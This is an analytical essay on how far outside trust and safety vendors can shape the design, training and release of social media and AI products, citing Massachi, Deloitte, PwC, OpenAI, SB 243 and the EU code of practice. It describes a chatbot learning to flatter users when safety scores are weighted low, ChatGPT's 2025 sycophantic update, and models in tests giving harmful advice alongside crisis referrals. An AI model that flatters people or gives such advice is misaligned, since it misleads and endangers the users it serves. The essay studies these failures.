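Even a buyer that wants safety may be buying it from the wrong source. Sahar Massachi, who worked on civic integrity at Facebook and co-founded the Integrity Institute, thinks much of the harm on social media comes from how companies design and tune their products. Massachi's *Understand integrity work in social media companies to make them change* describes how engineers adjust a feature, test the change on some users, and keep it if measures such as growth and engagement rise. After years of this, nearly every setting favours growth, so a safety team that changes one will usually reduce growth.

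Suppose a safety team stops strangers from commenting on teenagers' posts. Harassment falls, and total comments fall by 1%. Over the next year, three other teams each test a small exception that raises comments by 0.3%. Each test looks successful, but together the exceptions undo most of the protection without anyone intending to.

Massachi is writing about a company's own employees, but his argument is also a serious objection to relying on vendors. A vendor can delete harassing comments after they appear, but it doesn't decide who may comment, and it isn't in the meeting where someone proposes the exceptions. Massachi told All Tech Is Human (2022) that he prefers the word "integrity" to "trust and safety", partly because it suggests design and product work, while the older term suggests moderation and policy. Barrett makes a related complaint in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*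 (2020), that social media companies marginalised moderators by outsourcing them.

Deloitte's interviews support the objection. Only 65% of the companies consulted their own trust and safety staff when a product was still an idea, so an outside supplier is unlikely to have been involved that early. One vice-president said their company was less willing to outsource work that was closer to its own infrastructure. PwC expects trust and safety teams to move beyond routine work and start influencing product decisions, which suggests that even many in-house teams have little such influence now.

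Vendors can influence the design of an AI model more than that of a social network, where removing a post leaves the design unchanged. When a vendor labels examples or finds faults in an AI model, the developer can train the model on the results, which may change how it answers everyone. PwC's list of supplier services includes expert labels, synthetic examples of rare harms and tests by people who imitate attackers.

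However, the developer still decides how much the vendor's work counts. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to prefer whichever reply has the higher total score, and the total is the users' rating plus the vendor's safety score multiplied by a weight. A user has described a reckless plan, and the chatbot can flatter the user or raise doubts:

| Reply | Users' rating | Vendor's safety score | Total if safety has a weight of 0.25 | Total if safety has a weight of 1 |
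|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Doubtful | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The vendor has scored both replies sensibly, but the developer sets the weight, and the chatbot learns to flatter unless that weight is above 0.5. This is a new form of Massachi's problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that some of its testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it released the update anyway because users in a trial seemed to like it. An outside firm would probably have struggled to prevent the release too, since OpenAI's own testers could not.

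Developers also control most of the defaults, such as whether a chatbot remembers past conversations or engages in romantic role play. A vendor can recommend changes and set the defaults of its own software, which gives it more influence over businesses that build on another company's model. A small companion app usually can't retrain the model it rents, so choosing which filter to buy may be its main safety decision.

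Vendors have the least say over release, which developers decide themselves however much outside advice they take. A testing firm can report that a model helps with fraud, but it normally can't delay the launch, and its contract may prevent it from warning anyone else. PwC mentions one such decision by Anthropic, which in 2026 kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public after the model had found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities, and gave it to about 50 partner organisations for defensive work.

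### Compliance services for AI developers

Suppliers are already offering to help AI developers with new laws. PwC's list includes "AI governance and assurance", which means documenting how automated systems reach decisions so that a company can answer to regulators. ThroughLine, the helpline supplier, offers a free guide to SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots. These offers show that suppliers expect demand, but not that any developer has bought a service because of a law.

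The helpline contracts come closest, because ThroughLine's directory makes it easier to follow SB 243's rules on users who express suicidal thoughts. But OpenAI announced its localised helplines in November 2025, before the law took effect in January 2026. It may have bought the service to prepare for the law, to respond to lawsuits over suicides, or to help people in distress.

From July 2027, operators will also have to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. A developer could double this number by showing its banner twice as often, even if no more people called. The number also doesn't measure whether the chatbot gave harmful advice alongside the referral, as some models have done in tests. A consultant could make sure the developer counts every banner, but the developer would need a testing firm to find the harmful advice. A testing firm costs more than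 a consultant and may produce results the developer would rather not have.

European rules give developers more reason to pay for that kind of testing. In 2025 the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI to help developers comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, with exceptions such as models similar to one already shown to be safe. These developers are still paying for compliance, but it includes an attempt to find faults as well as a document. If only a few firms are qualified, most of the leading developers may hire the same ones.
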